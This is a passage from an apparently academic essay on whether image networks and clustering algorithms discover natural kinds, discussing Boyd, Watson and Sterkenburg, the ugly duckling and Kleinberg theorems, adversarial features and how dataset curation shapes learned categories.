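Cats are the easiest case for a network because the visible properties in the cluster reliably indicate the others. An animal with a cat's head and fur nearly always has a cat's heart and cats for parents.

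The category "human face" fits Boyd's account well, even though a face is a body part and not a species. Because of shared ancestry and the way embryos develop, almost everyone has two eyes above a nose and a mouth, and someone who sees these can infer a skull and a brain behind them. The same causes apply to other mammals, whose faces have a common origin with ours. The face units that Prince and colleagues lesioned, which also helped with dogs, may therefore fit the natural kind better than the word "human" does. Many face units respond weakly to cartoon faces, but this doesn't count against them as units for real faces, because a cartoon has no skull.

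Dog breeds exist because people made them, so a strict reading of the Stanford definition would disqualify them for reflecting human actions. Brigandt points out that "natural" in this debate refers to the structure of reality, including social reality, and doesn't mean "not made by people". This reading is better because breeders keep a breed's properties together by choosing parents from a closed pedigree, and Dalmatians have a high rate of inherited deafness whatever anyone thinks about them.

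It is harder to say whether chairs are a natural category. Their makers copy earlier designs and build for bodies of roughly the same shape, so there is also a cause for their seats being at about knee height. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many philosophers accept some artefacts, such as canoes and hand axes, as natural kinds. But beanbags and bar stools fit the cluster poorly, and we learn little about one chair by studying another.

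Whether a category is natural has little to do with how hard it is to recognise. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. *Empiricism without Magic* (Buckner, 2018) recounts that chairs have since become a routine test category for image networks.

A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a rose in a wheat field is a weed. Nothing in the plant makes it one, and a photograph won't always show what the farmer wanted. But weeds overlap with a real kind, the plants that ploughing favours because they grow fast and scatter many seeds. A network that groups dandelions and thistles on bare soil may have found some of those. A researcher who labelled that group "weeds" would be naming it after the human category it overlaps with.

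Dupré once suggested that ordinary people were entitled to call whales fish. He later wrote, "Regrettably, I have had to admit that whales are not fish", because almost everyone in his culture had stopped calling them fish. Khalidi thinks he conceded for the wrong reason. People followed the biologists because they were interested in the same things, and whales have no gills, bear live young and share many other properties with mammals. If "fish" covers every aquatic animal that people harvest, including crayfish and jellyfish, it predicts nothing new.

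Even if whales are excluded, fish have no essence and do not form a complete branch of the evolutionary tree. Most of the more than 30,000 species have gills, fins and scales and are cold-blooded, but lungfish breathe air, bluefin tuna are warm-blooded and sharks lack typical scales. Khalidi counts fish as a natural kind because these properties still tend to occur together. A network might group dolphins with sharks because both have streamlined bodies and appear against blue water, or it might separate them by their tails, which are horizontal in dolphins and vertical in sharks. The training objective doesn't specify which of these visible features reflect ancestry.

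Jade is a clear case of one visual category that covers two kinds. The name applies to jadeite, a sodium aluminium silicate, and to nephrite, a calcium magnesium silicate that usually contains iron. They differ in structure and density, but carved pieces can look almost identical. A network could group them as smooth green carvings without separating the minerals. It might also separate them better than chance by recognising later styles of carving rather than any difference between the minerals themselves, because Chinese carvers worked mainly in nephrite until jadeite from Burma became common in the eighteenth century.

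A toy cat shows the opposite failure, in which a visual category includes things that don't belong to the kind. A good toy has the ears, eyes and markings of a cat, but none of the ancestry or biology that would justify further inferences. A network may well separate the two by seams and synthetic fur, but nothing in an objective that uses only images makes that difference more important than the one between a tabby and a black cat.

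Suppose a picture agency stamps its logo on every photograph it sells. The marks look the same, and one piece of software produces them all, so "pictures with this watermark" meets Boyd's requirements. The category also supports inferences, for example about where a photograph came from and perhaps what camera took it. If most of the agency's pictures are of horses, the logo also predicts horses, but only because of what the agency sells. So a common cause isn't enough to make a category relevant to what the photographs show.

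### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

People can recognise the watermark once someone points it out, but Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what to make of useful features that people can't recognise. His evidence comes from adversarial examples. In a famous one, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first thought such errors came from noise, meaning accidental details of the training images. But pictures designed to fool one network often fool others, and even produce the same wrong label, which is hard to explain if each network has learned different accidental details.

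A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues made the noise explanation much less likely. They altered pictures slightly until a network gave the wrong answer, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong answers as labels. A picture that people would still call a cat might be labeled "dog". The new network nevertheless did well on ordinary photographs it had never seen, so the alterations must have contained something that also helps to identify real dogs. Networks trained on images without such features were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

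Buckner argues that the usefulness of these features doesn't show that they are real properties of dogs, because a useful feature may be an artefact of how the data was recorded or processed. We can use a lens flare to work out where the sun is, for example, but the glowing discs in the photograph were not in the scene, and their size and colour depend on the lens.

One of Buckner's examples comes from engineering, where a signal is often approximated by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the approximation overshoots just after the jump. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump, but with any finite number of waves the peak stays above about 1.18. The peak is therefore very good evidence of where the jump is, but it overstates the signal's height, which never exceeds 1. Similarly, an image network might have a feature that predicts "dog" because of how its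 layers process fur, even though the feature doesn't measure any single property of dogs.

A feature that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have more types of colour-detecting cell than we do, and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. If those contrasts affect which mate a bird chooses, they are as real as the markings we can see. So a category can be natural even if humans can't recognise it, and some categories we do recognise, such as "weed", aren't natural.

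The comparison with birds only partly applies to networks trained on photographs, because ordinary cameras record three colours, chosen to suit human eyes, and block most ultraviolet light. A network can detect faint patterns in these pictures that people overlook, but it can't recover a colour the camera didn't record.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell real features from artefacts. The first is to trace where a feature comes from. Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures until researchers traced these to the step size of one operation and changed the method. The second is to run many different methods on the same data, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. This only works if researchers know which differences between methods matter. The third is to change the feature in the world and see what else changes. If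 dyeing a bird's feathers made other birds behave differently, that would show that the colour matters to them, whereas erasing a watermark from a photo of a horse has no effect on the horse. Buckner accepts that this test may be too strict for sciences that can't intervene on what they study.

Buckner's argument is open to three objections. First, he treats "non-robust", the term Ilyas and colleagues use for these features, as meaning incomprehensible to humans. But a non-robust feature is one that no longer reliably predicts the label after a small, deliberate change to the image, and people could understand a feature that is fragile in this way. Second, the experiment measured usefulness on new photographs of the same general sort, so a watermark on most of the dog pictures would also pass the test. The result is good evidence that the features aren't noise, but it doesn't show whether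 they are properties of dogs or effects of how people photograph them. Third, the networks had learned from labels, which determined what counted as useful. In a self-supervised network, a feature is useful if it helps to match crops or fill in missing patches, and it may not predict any category.

Buckner himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is that an artefact is usually defined as something unwanted. The director J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so by that definition they weren't artefacts. Similarly, the watermark is a nuisance to someone studying horses but evidence to someone tracing stolen photographs. This supports Brigandt's view that we need to know what a category is for before asking whether it is a good one. Once the question is about horses, though, the watermark is irrelevant whatever anyone prefers, so the answer isn't a matter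 of taste.

Quine's evolutionary argument gives some reason to expect that natural categories and the ones humans recognise will usually match, since a creature that saw similarities in the wrong places would have made poor predictions about food and predators. This is a fair reason to trust people's visual judgement about cats and faces, but a much weaker reason to trust it about silicates, which our ancestors didn't need to tell apart, or to dismiss a network's feature because nobody can say what it looks like.

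## Whether grouping by similarity can discover natural kinds

Quine thought that people are born with a sense of which things are similar and use it to sort the world into kinds. Computers can also sort things by similarity, using clustering algorithms. In 2023 David Watson argued in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that people learn to identify natural kinds by clustering or something like it. Tom Sterkenburg replied in the same journal that most of the work of identifying kinds happens before clustering starts. Their dispute matters for image networks because researchers can cluster a network's embeddings and may find groups that nobody has named.

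### Cats, dogs and their breeds

A clustering algorithm divides a collection into groups of similar things without any examples of the right groups. In k-means, someone chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each item to its nearest centre. Hierarchical clustering produces a tree in which large groups divide into smaller ones, and people choose where to cut it.

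Watson's example is a collection of photographs of cats and dogs, with two breeds of each. Ideally, sorting the photographs into two clusters separates the species, and sorting them into four separates the breeds. Watson considers both results right, because they are answers to different questions.

With k-means, the smaller groups don't always fit inside the larger ones, because the algorithm starts again for each value of k. Suppose four items lie at positions 0, 4, 6 and 10 on a line. The best two groups are {0, 4} and {6, 10}, but the best three are {0}, {4, 6} and {10}. The items at 4 and 6 are apart when there are two groups and together when there are three, which can't happen in a family tree.

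Watson defends the claim that we learn to identify natural kinds by clustering algorithms or "something very much like them". His argument has roughly four steps:

1. What matters about a way of thinking is what it computes, whether in a brain or on a chip.
2. People often identify kinds by comparing things with a typical example, as doctors do with cases, or by dividing large groups into smaller ones, as Linnaeus did with species.
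3. K-means compares things with a typical example, and hierarchical clustering divides large groups into smaller ones.
4. So people identify kinds by clustering or something like it.

The third step is the weakest. We can draw both Linnaeus's classification and a hierarchical algorithm's output as trees, but as Sterkenburg points out, this doesn't show that Linnaeus used the same method as the algorithm.

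Watson rejects a stronger claim, that natural kinds are whatever clustering ought to find under ideal conditions. The claim is attractive because it replaces an obscure question with a procedure, much as Alan Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with a test. But some kinds might depend on similarities too vague to measure, on evidence that nobody can collect, or on a calculation that would take longer than the universe will last. "Ideal conditions" might also simply mean conditions in which clustering finds natural kinds, which would make the claim circular.

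In *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, Mollema (2024) notes that Watson overlooks the view that everything physical is computable in principle. But even if that view is correct, clustering may not be the right computation, so Watson's rejection still seems sound.

### What people decide before the clustering starts

Sterkenburg's main objection is that a clustering algorithm needs data and a measure of similarity, and that these may largely determine which categories it finds. Suppose we have four photographs, showing a cat on grass, a cat in snow, a car on grass and a car in snow. We give each photograph one number for shape (1 for a cat, 0 for a car) and one for background (1 for grass, 0 for snow).

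With k = 2, k-means can group the photographs by shape or by background, and the total squared distance is 1 either way. If we count differences in shape twice, the total for grouping by background rises to 2, so the algorithm separates cats from cars. If we count differences in background twice, it separates grass from snow. The same algorithm therefore produces different categories depending on how we measure similarity.

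Sterkenburg accepts that fast algorithms can reveal patterns in large collections that people would have missed. He also accepts that the groups depend on further choices built into each algorithm, as well as on the similarity measure. But he objects that no theory explains why those further choices should favour natural kinds.

In *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, Watson (2023) answers that he never meant that every clustering algorithm identifies natural kinds, since many produce far-fetched groups. His argument requires only that some algorithms identify some kinds. According to Mollema's account of the reply, Watson also treats the choice of similarity measure as part of the algorithm. Supervised learning depends on similar choices, since people decide which error to minimise. The idea of an algorithm without any such choices would be empty.

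This is a fair point about algorithms, but it makes the claim of discovery less impressive. If the similarity measure is part of the algorithm, so is the decision to count shape twice, and the person who made that decision had already supplied much of what the algorithm needed to find the cats.

Watson also proposes that a good clustering should be stable when researchers repeat it on different samples and should extend to new data. Both tests help detect patterns that arise by chance. But if we count background twice when measuring similarity, the division into grass and snow will pass both tests as easily as the division into cats and cars, as will a grouping by watermark.

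A better test uses information that the clustering did not. Cancer researchers sometimes cluster patients and check whether survival times differ between the groups. A clear difference suggests that the groups support inferences about hidden properties, as natural kinds should. Researchers could similarly cluster photographs of unfamiliar insects and check whether the insects in each cluster share a diet or have similar DNA.

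The blog post *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* points out that such checks are not part of clustering. An algorithm constructs clusters, it argues, and someone else has to identify them with kinds. This seems right. Watson concludes that clustering or something like it is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds. That is compatible with the post's view but probably too strong, because physicists predicted the positron from an equation before anyone had examples of positrons to group.

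Mollema thinks both sides go too far. Whether a group is a natural kind is an empirical question, so an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate one. But Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so loose that almost any mental process would make the claim true. Everyday words such as "water" also follow people's habits as much as nature. Mollema would therefore drop "natural" and say only that we identify "kinds" by clustering.

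The criticism of the loose wording is fair, but dropping "natural" altogether goes too far. Boyd's natural kinds don't need essences, even if everyday use of "water" may not follow a chemical one, and people could recognise cats and faces long before they had any biology.

### The ugly duckling

An algorithm can't avoid choosing a similarity measure by counting every property equally. Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem implying that when every property counts equally, a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling.

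Suppose a tabby, a black cat and a car are the only things in the world, and that every possible group of them corresponds to a property.

| Property | Tabby | Black cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tabby | Yes | No | No |
| Is the black cat | No | Yes | No |
| Is the car | No | No | Yes |
| Is a cat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the tabby or the car | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the black cat or the car | No | Yes | Yes |
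| Exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two cats share two properties, "is a cat" and "exists". The tabby and the car also share two, "is the tabby or the car" and "exists". The black cat and the car share two as well. If we measure similarity by dividing the number of shared properties by the number that at least one of the two has, every pair scores 2/6. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

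Quine pointed out that to rule out "is the tabby or the car" as not a real property, we would need to count only properties shared by significantly similar things, and significant similarity is no clearer a notion than similarity itself.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, also argues against excluding the odd properties. One influential theory allows properties to be combined with "and" but not with "or" or "not". This leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two things are similar at all. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give more weight to natural or important ones. If "is a cat" has a weight of 10 and every other property has a weight of 1, the two cats have a similarity of 11/15, or 0.73, while each cat's similarity to the car is only 2/15, or 0.13.

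This gives the right answer only because we already knew to favour the property "cat". An algorithm meant to discover natural kinds can't start with a list of natural properties.

Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats the ugly duckling and Goodman's "grue" emerald as cases of the same general theorem. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer "cat" to "tabby or car", or "green" to "grue", but natural selection may have given people good initial weights for properties, and evidence can improve them. The theorem shows that an algorithm must weight some properties more than others, not that all weightings are equally good.

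### Three conditions that no rule can meet

Besides a similarity measure, an algorithm needs a rule that takes the distance between every pair of items and divides the items into groups. In 2002 Jon Kleinberg proved that no such rule can meet three reasonable-sounding conditions at once.

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups. Measuring in inches instead of centimetres should make no difference.
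- Richness: for every possible division of the items, there are some distances for which the rule returns it.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks.

Suppose a rule meets all three conditions for two cats and a car. By richness, some set of distances, say 5 between every pair, must make the rule put each item in its own group. Another set, say 1 between the cats and 10 between the car and each cat, must make it group the cats and leave the car alone.

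Multiplying this last set of distances by 5 puts the cats 5 apart and the car 50 from each. Scale invariance requires the rule to keep the cats together. But we can also reach these distances by starting with all three items 5 apart and moving the car away. The rule put each item in its own group at the start, so every distance was between groups, and none has shrunk. Consistency therefore requires the rule to keep the cats apart, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because multiplying by a large enough number always makes every distance at least as large as it was in the starting position.

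Any two of the conditions are compatible. Each of these simple rules for three items meets two of them:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Keep joining the closest groups until two remain | Richness, because it never returns one group or three |
| Join items less than 5 apart | Scale invariance, because changing the units can change the groups |
| Join items no further apart than half the largest distance | Consistency, because moving one item away can make the other two join |

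Sterkenburg cites Kleinberg's theorem as a reason to doubt that clustering has any principled connection with natural divisions. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, think the problem is how Kleinberg stated it. His consistency condition is meant to capture the idea that a division remains at least as good when its groups become tighter and better separated, but it also requires that no other division become better than that one.

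Watson's cats and dogs show the difference. One quality measure that Ackerman and Ben-David propose, the "weakest link", is the longest step needed to get from one member of a group to another through other members, divided by the shortest distance between groups. Lower scores are better. Suppose neighbouring animals of one breed are 1 apart and the four breeds are all 10 apart from each other. Dividing the animals by breed scores 1/10, or 0.1, and dividing them by species scores 10/10, or 1.

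If we then move all the dogs until they are 1,000 from the cats, the breeds still score 0.1, but the species now score 10/1,000, or 0.01. Under Kleinberg's condition, a rule that grouped the animals by breed before the move must do so again, even though the species are now much better separated. Ackerman and Ben-David require only that the breeds' score not get worse. They restate all three conditions for measures of quality instead of rules, and the restated conditions don't conflict. Several measures satisfy all three.

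This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem makes clustering incoherent, but it doesn't settle which of the measures to use, and a good score shows only that groups are well separated under the distances someone supplied. Still, Watson doesn't need one rule that works for every imaginable collection, so the theorem is a weaker objection to his claim than the fact that clusters depend on the data and the similarity measure.

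### When a network learns what counts as similar

In the four-photograph example, a person chose how much weight to give shape and background. DINO and SimCLR learned from photographs which images should have similar embeddings, without anyone choosing such weights.

This answers part of Sterkenburg's objection. A person needs to know something about cats to write a rule that groups them by shape, but much less to crop photographs and match the crops. Moutakanni and colleagues' network learned most of ImageNet's categories with little more than this cropping and matching.

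The rest of the objection now applies to the choice of photographs and augmentations, which can lead a network to group by background just as our weights did. The network is also no exception to the ugly duckling theorem, because its design makes some combinations of pixels easier to compute than others and it therefore never weights all possible properties equally.

Kleinberg's theorem still applies to clustering the embeddings, because it holds no matter where the distances come from. But it may matter less in practice, because k-means can satisfy a modified version of Kleinberg's conditions if a network's embeddings form tight groups that are far apart.

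Watson gives a reason to expect that learned similarities reflect more than people's choices. According to the manifold hypothesis, data with very many measurements usually vary in far fewer ways. Photographs of one cat, for example, differ mainly in the cat's pose, the light, the background and the position of the camera. A network that learns these few ways of varying can use them to compare photographs, instead of comparing pixel by pixel.

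The hypothesis has some theoretical and experimental support, and it helps explain why learning without labels works. But only one of the four kinds of variation in this example, the pose, comes from the cat. A network could learn the structure of a photograph collection very well without distinguishing variation due to the animals from variation due to the photographers.

### Scoring clusters against ImageNet

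Researchers often test image clusters against ImageNet's labels. They divide the photographs' embeddings into 1,000 clusters without using the labels, then pair each cluster with a different category so that the cluster's category matches the label for as many photographs as possible. The score is the share of photographs that match. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues reached 61.6% with self-supervised vision transformers in *Exploring the Limits of Deep Image Clustering using Pretrained Models* (2023).

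Random clusters would score a few per cent at most, so the embeddings clearly capture much of how ImageNet divides the world. The score is lower than the 78.3% that a small DINO network achieved with a vote among labelled neighbours. The networks and methods differ, but voting is also easier because the labels mark where one category ends and the next begins.

The researchers used the number of categories, though not the labels. Suppose each of 500 clusters combines two categories of equal size, but the clustering is otherwise perfect. Each cluster can match only one of its two categories, so the score is 50%. If 2,000 clusters each contain exactly half of one category, the score is again 50%, because half the clusters have no category left to match. Watson's four breed clusters would also score 50% against the labels "cat" and "dog", although he considers them as correct as the two species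 clusters.

Researchers could instead let several clusters match the same category. The four breeds would then score 100%, but so would a clustering that put every photograph in its own cluster.

The k-means objective can't determine the number of clusters either. For items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, the total squared distance is 101 with one cluster, 1 with two and 0 with four. Ackerman and Ben-David point out that objectives like this usually favour finer divisions, so they allow fair comparisons only between clusterings with the same number of clusters. K-means will also split a collection that has no groups. Given evenly spaced items on a line and k = 2, it cuts the line near the middle.

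The score measures how well the clusters match ImageNet's categories, which people chose, and the labels people gave the photographs. A clustering that separated male and female birds of the same species would have found a real biological difference, but it would lose marks because ImageNet has no such categories. The score is therefore evidence about natural kinds only where there is another reason to think people's categories are natural, as there is for cats.

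In *Clustering Nature at Its Joints*, Li (2022) argues that a way of evaluating clusters can point to natural kinds only if it doesn't depend on human interests. One of Li's examples suggests that successful prediction might be such a test. Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements and correctly predicted some of their properties. Sorting the elements by whether they occur in doorknobs might help a manufacturer, but it wouldn't have helped Mendeleev make those predictions.

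Labels can also make a division seem more natural than it is. Ward (2026) argues in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning* that male and female brains are not two natural kinds, partly on the grounds that sorting things into categories supplied by people is different from scientific classification. When researchers clustered 2,176 human brains, the common types appeared about as often in women as in men.

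An algorithm trained on brain data labeled "male" and "female" searches for any difference that separates the two groups, however slight. A clustering algorithm works without labels and can fail to find a division that people expected, so its result is more informative when it does find one. A failure isn't conclusive, because different measurements of the same brains might produce different clusters. Ward concludes that some unsupervised methods might help identify natural kinds if researchers use them cautiously.

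## How the learned categories change when the training images change

A clustering algorithm can only find divisions that are present in its photographs, and a collection of photographs can misrepresent the world. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% show the animal underwater. Leatherbacks spend nearly all their lives at sea, but the females come ashore to lay eggs, and people with ordinary cameras can get close to them then.

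The link between turtles and beaches is a dataset statistic that comes from frequency, because people photograph turtles on sand far more often than in deep water. Other dataset statistics come from framing, because photographers usually put the animal in the middle and make it large. The rest come from selection, because the people who build a collection keep some pictures and discard others.

Choi and Lim found the beach features with a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's embeddings. To separate features of the turtle from features of its surroundings, they covered the part of the picture where a feature was active and measured how much this reduced the picture's match with the name "leatherback turtle". CLIP scored the matches, which weakens the test, because CLIP learned from captioned photographs and may itself treat sand as part of a turtle picture.

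A more direct approach is to change the training images, keep the objective and the network the same, and see which categories change.

### One object in the middle

Methods that match two crops of a photograph work best when both crops show the same thing. In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) suspected that these methods succeed because an ImageNet photograph usually shows one object near the centre.

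Researchers trained the same network with MoCo v2, a contrastive method, on three sets of about 118,000 images each. The first set contained everyday scenes from the COCO collection, the second contained single objects cut out of those scenes using hand-drawn boxes, and the third was a random tenth of ImageNet. They then trained simple classifiers on the networks' embeddings and tested them on whole scenes, on single objects cut from those scenes, and on ImageNet. They measured mean average precision on the first two tests and accuracy on the third.

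| Training images | Whole scenes | Single objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| Objects cut from COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

Training on single objects made the network 3.4 points better at recognising single objects but 4.8 points worse on whole scenes. Purushwalkam and Gupta conclude that these methods succeed because of how the training photographs are framed. These numbers don't support so strong a conclusion, since the network trained on untidy scenes did nearly as well on single objects as the others. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) reports that MoCo works well on both kinds of collection. The cut-out objects also include some human knowledge, because a person had to decide where each object began and ended.

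Framing has a clearer effect on what the network learns to ignore. Purushwalkam and Gupta measured how reliably a network's best units kept firing for a category when part of the object was hidden, when the camera moved around it, or when a different member of the category replaced it. MoCo v2, trained on all of ImageNet, scored higher than a network trained with labels for hidden parts (84.2 against 80.9), but lower for changes of viewpoint (85.2 against 89.5) and different members of a category (62.5 against 66.1). Cropping a photograph of a chair can hide its legs but cannot show the chair from another angle.

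Purushwalkam and Gupta followed regions through video clips and trained the network to match each region with the same region later in the clip. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.3% to 36.5%, and the viewpoint score rose from 81.6 to 85.0. Matching whole frames from different moments didn't help on ImageNet (29.3%). Matching across time seems to help mainly when the method can tell which part of the picture to follow. People had still influenced which clips were used, because the clips came from a collection made for testing object-tracking programs.

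### How often each thing appears

ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs in each of its 1,000 categories. In most image collections, and in daily life, some categories appear more often than others. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that several popular training objectives have a built-in assumption that categories are equally common.

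One of these objectives, called MSN, assigns each view of a photograph to a set of groups by giving it a probability for each. Training minimises

(average mismatch between two views' probabilities) − λH(p̄),

where p̄ is the average of the probabilities over a batch and H is its entropy, which is highest when all the groups are the same size. The second term prevents collapse, since putting every photograph in one group would make H zero.

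Suppose a batch has 90 photographs of cats and 10 of cars, half of the photographs show grass and half show gravel, and the network has two groups. Dividing the batch into cats and cars gives p̄ = (0.9, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.33. Dividing it into grass and gravel gives p̄ = (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. If the views match equally well either way, the division into grass and gravel scores better on the objective. With 50 cats and 50 cars, the two divisions would score the same.

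Assran and colleagues trained models on ImageNet using batches drawn from only a few categories each, eight for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. Over the whole of training, each photograph was still as likely to appear as with ordinary batches. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for each of the other two. A masked autoencoder, whose training objective does not compare images within a batch, lost 0.1 points.

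Another possible explanation for SimCLR's decline is that it trains the network to tell each image apart from every other image in the batch. With eight categories in a batch of 4,096, each cat photograph is set against 511 other cats. But MSN and VICReg don't train networks this way and declined more, which favours the explanation based on equal group sizes. The networks' accuracy at estimating distance hardly changed, so the damage was mostly to the learned categories.

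Real collections don't present categories two at a time, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to ordinary training. But their direction matches other findings. Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021), in *Divide and Contrast*, trained contrastive networks on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photographs, and got much poorer features than from ImageNet. They attributed this to the mix of categories, in which a few are very common and many are rare.

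DINOv2 and DINOv3 use a step from an earlier method, SwAV, that spreads each batch of images about equally across the network's outputs. This is a fairly mild constraint, because DINOv2 has about 128,000 outputs and can spread cats over as many as needed. But because the training objective favors equal groups, its designers have a reason to balance the training photographs too.

### Choosing pictures by their likeness to other pictures

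*DINOv2* (2023) started with 1.2 billion images from the web and several collections that people had already organised, including ImageNet and a set of landmarks. A self-supervised network turned every image into an embedding. For each picture in a large organised collection, the researchers typically kept the four web images with the most similar embeddings. For small collections, they sampled web images from the matching clusters. The resulting training set had 142 million images.

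Nobody labelled the web images, and the procedure used no captions. But the network that measured similarity was trained on ImageNet's pictures, which illustrate a list of categories. The list therefore influenced which web images the team kept, even though the network was never given the category names.

To measure the effect, the team also trained a network on 142 million images picked at random from the same source. A linear probe on ImageNet scored 83.3% with the random images and 85.8% with the chosen ones. On iNaturalist 2021, a test of plant and animal species, the scores were 76.4% and 86.4%. The network trained on random images was slightly better at labelling the regions of a scene (48.5 against 47.7 on ADE20K). Choosing pictures that resemble ImageNet evidently helps most with distinctions like those between ImageNet's categories.

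In the same experiments, the team trained one network on the full ImageNet, with about 22,000 categories, and another on the same collection without the 1,000 categories in the usual test. Accuracy on those 1,000 fell only from 85.9% to 85.3%. A network can apparently learn features that distinguish a category without seeing the photographs collected for it. But the other 21,000 categories included many close relatives of the removed ones, so the removed categories were far from unfamiliar.

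For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training images from their Instagram pictures. In the first, they clustered the pictures at five levels, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 large ones, and then sampled evenly so that common subjects didn't dominate. In the second, they retrieved pictures similar to those in chosen collections, as for DINOv2. They trained a network on each selection for a shortened run.

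| Training images | ImageNet, vote among neighbours | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pictures | 80.1% | 84.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Evened out by clustering | 79.4% | 85.4% | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| Retrieved by similarity | 84.0% | 86.7% | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| DINOv3's final mixture | 84.6% | 87.2% | 72.8% | 87.0% |

Clustering changes how often each subject appears without targeting a particular list of categories. It raised the score on species by 11 points and slightly lowered the ImageNet vote. Retrieval selects pictures that resemble those in chosen collections, and it raised the ImageNet vote by about 4 points. So how often each subject appeared mattered a great deal for telling species apart, while some of the success on ImageNet came from choosing pictures that look like ImageNet.

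When networks were trained on raw Instagram pictures, filtered only by the site's own moderation and its users' taste, photographs of the same ImageNet category still lay close enough together for the vote to be right 80.1% of the time. Selection by the builders therefore can't be the main reason that these networks group cats with cats. That selection matters more for beetles and orchids, which few people post.

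These figures may overstate how much the finer details of selection matter. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports that a network trained on 161 million images, chosen by a simpler procedure, matched or beat models trained on the DINOv2 and DINOv3 collections at tasks such as labelling regions. The builders credit their training objective. But they chose the images using embeddings from DINOv2, so ImageNet indirectly influenced this collection too.

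### Guessing where a picture came from

A neural network can learn to tell which large image collection a picture came from, which would be impossible if the collections were all fair samples of the same visual world. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to do this for YFCC and two general collections of web images, CC and DataComp. It was right for 84.7% of new pictures, when guessing would be right for 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse as many examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three random samples from YFCC alone, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

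Networks trained without labels also learn the differences between image collections. Liu and He trained a linear probe on the frozen embeddings of a masked autoencoder, which had been trained only on ImageNet, to identify which collection an image came from. The probe scored 76.2%, so the information was already in the embeddings. They also trained contrastive networks on one collection each and tested them on the others. Each network did best on images from the collection it was trained on. A network trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76 on new YFCC images and 2.67 on DataComp images, while a network trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.77 on DataComp images.

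The networks may be detecting differences in what the collections contain, or traces left by the software that processed their pictures. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on what was left.

| What the network received | Correct collection |
|---|---|
| The original picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
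| A map of what kind of thing is at each point | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |

A caption doesn't show how software compressed or resized a picture, so the collections must differ in content. Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (*What Are We Really Measuring*, 2026) reply that the networks can tell which collection a picture came from mostly because of resizing. The collections store pictures at different sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. When the trained networks were given 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, they assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, which is typical of CC, they assigned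 about half to CC. Shrinking every picture to half the final size and then enlarging it lowered accuracy on real pictures from about 85% to about 70%.

These tests show that size is a large part of the signal. Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that the collections barely differ in content, because clustering DINOv2's embeddings into three groups matched the three collections for only 46.95% of pictures. But three clusters will capture the largest divisions among photographs, perhaps between people, places and products, and there is little reason to expect the source to be one of them. A linear probe on the same embeddings identified the right collection 66.9% of the time. That figure may partly reflect traces of size, but together with the captions it suggests a moderate difference in content that clustering is not sensitive enough to detect.

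The traces left by resizing are a warning that a network's categories may reflect a picture's source rather than its content. These traces predict the source well, survive the usual augmentations, and, unlike watermarks, are invisible to people.

### Networks and monkeys that never saw a face

The strictest test of whether a category depends on the training images is to remove it from them. Le and colleagues removed faces in 2012, and their best face unit got much worse. Later experiments with networks and animals seem to give conflicting results about what remains of a category after its images are removed.

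Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet after removing all images containing faces from its training set. The network still developed face-selective modules and was not significantly worse than a normally trained network at categorising faces or telling them apart, but its modules were less specific to faces.

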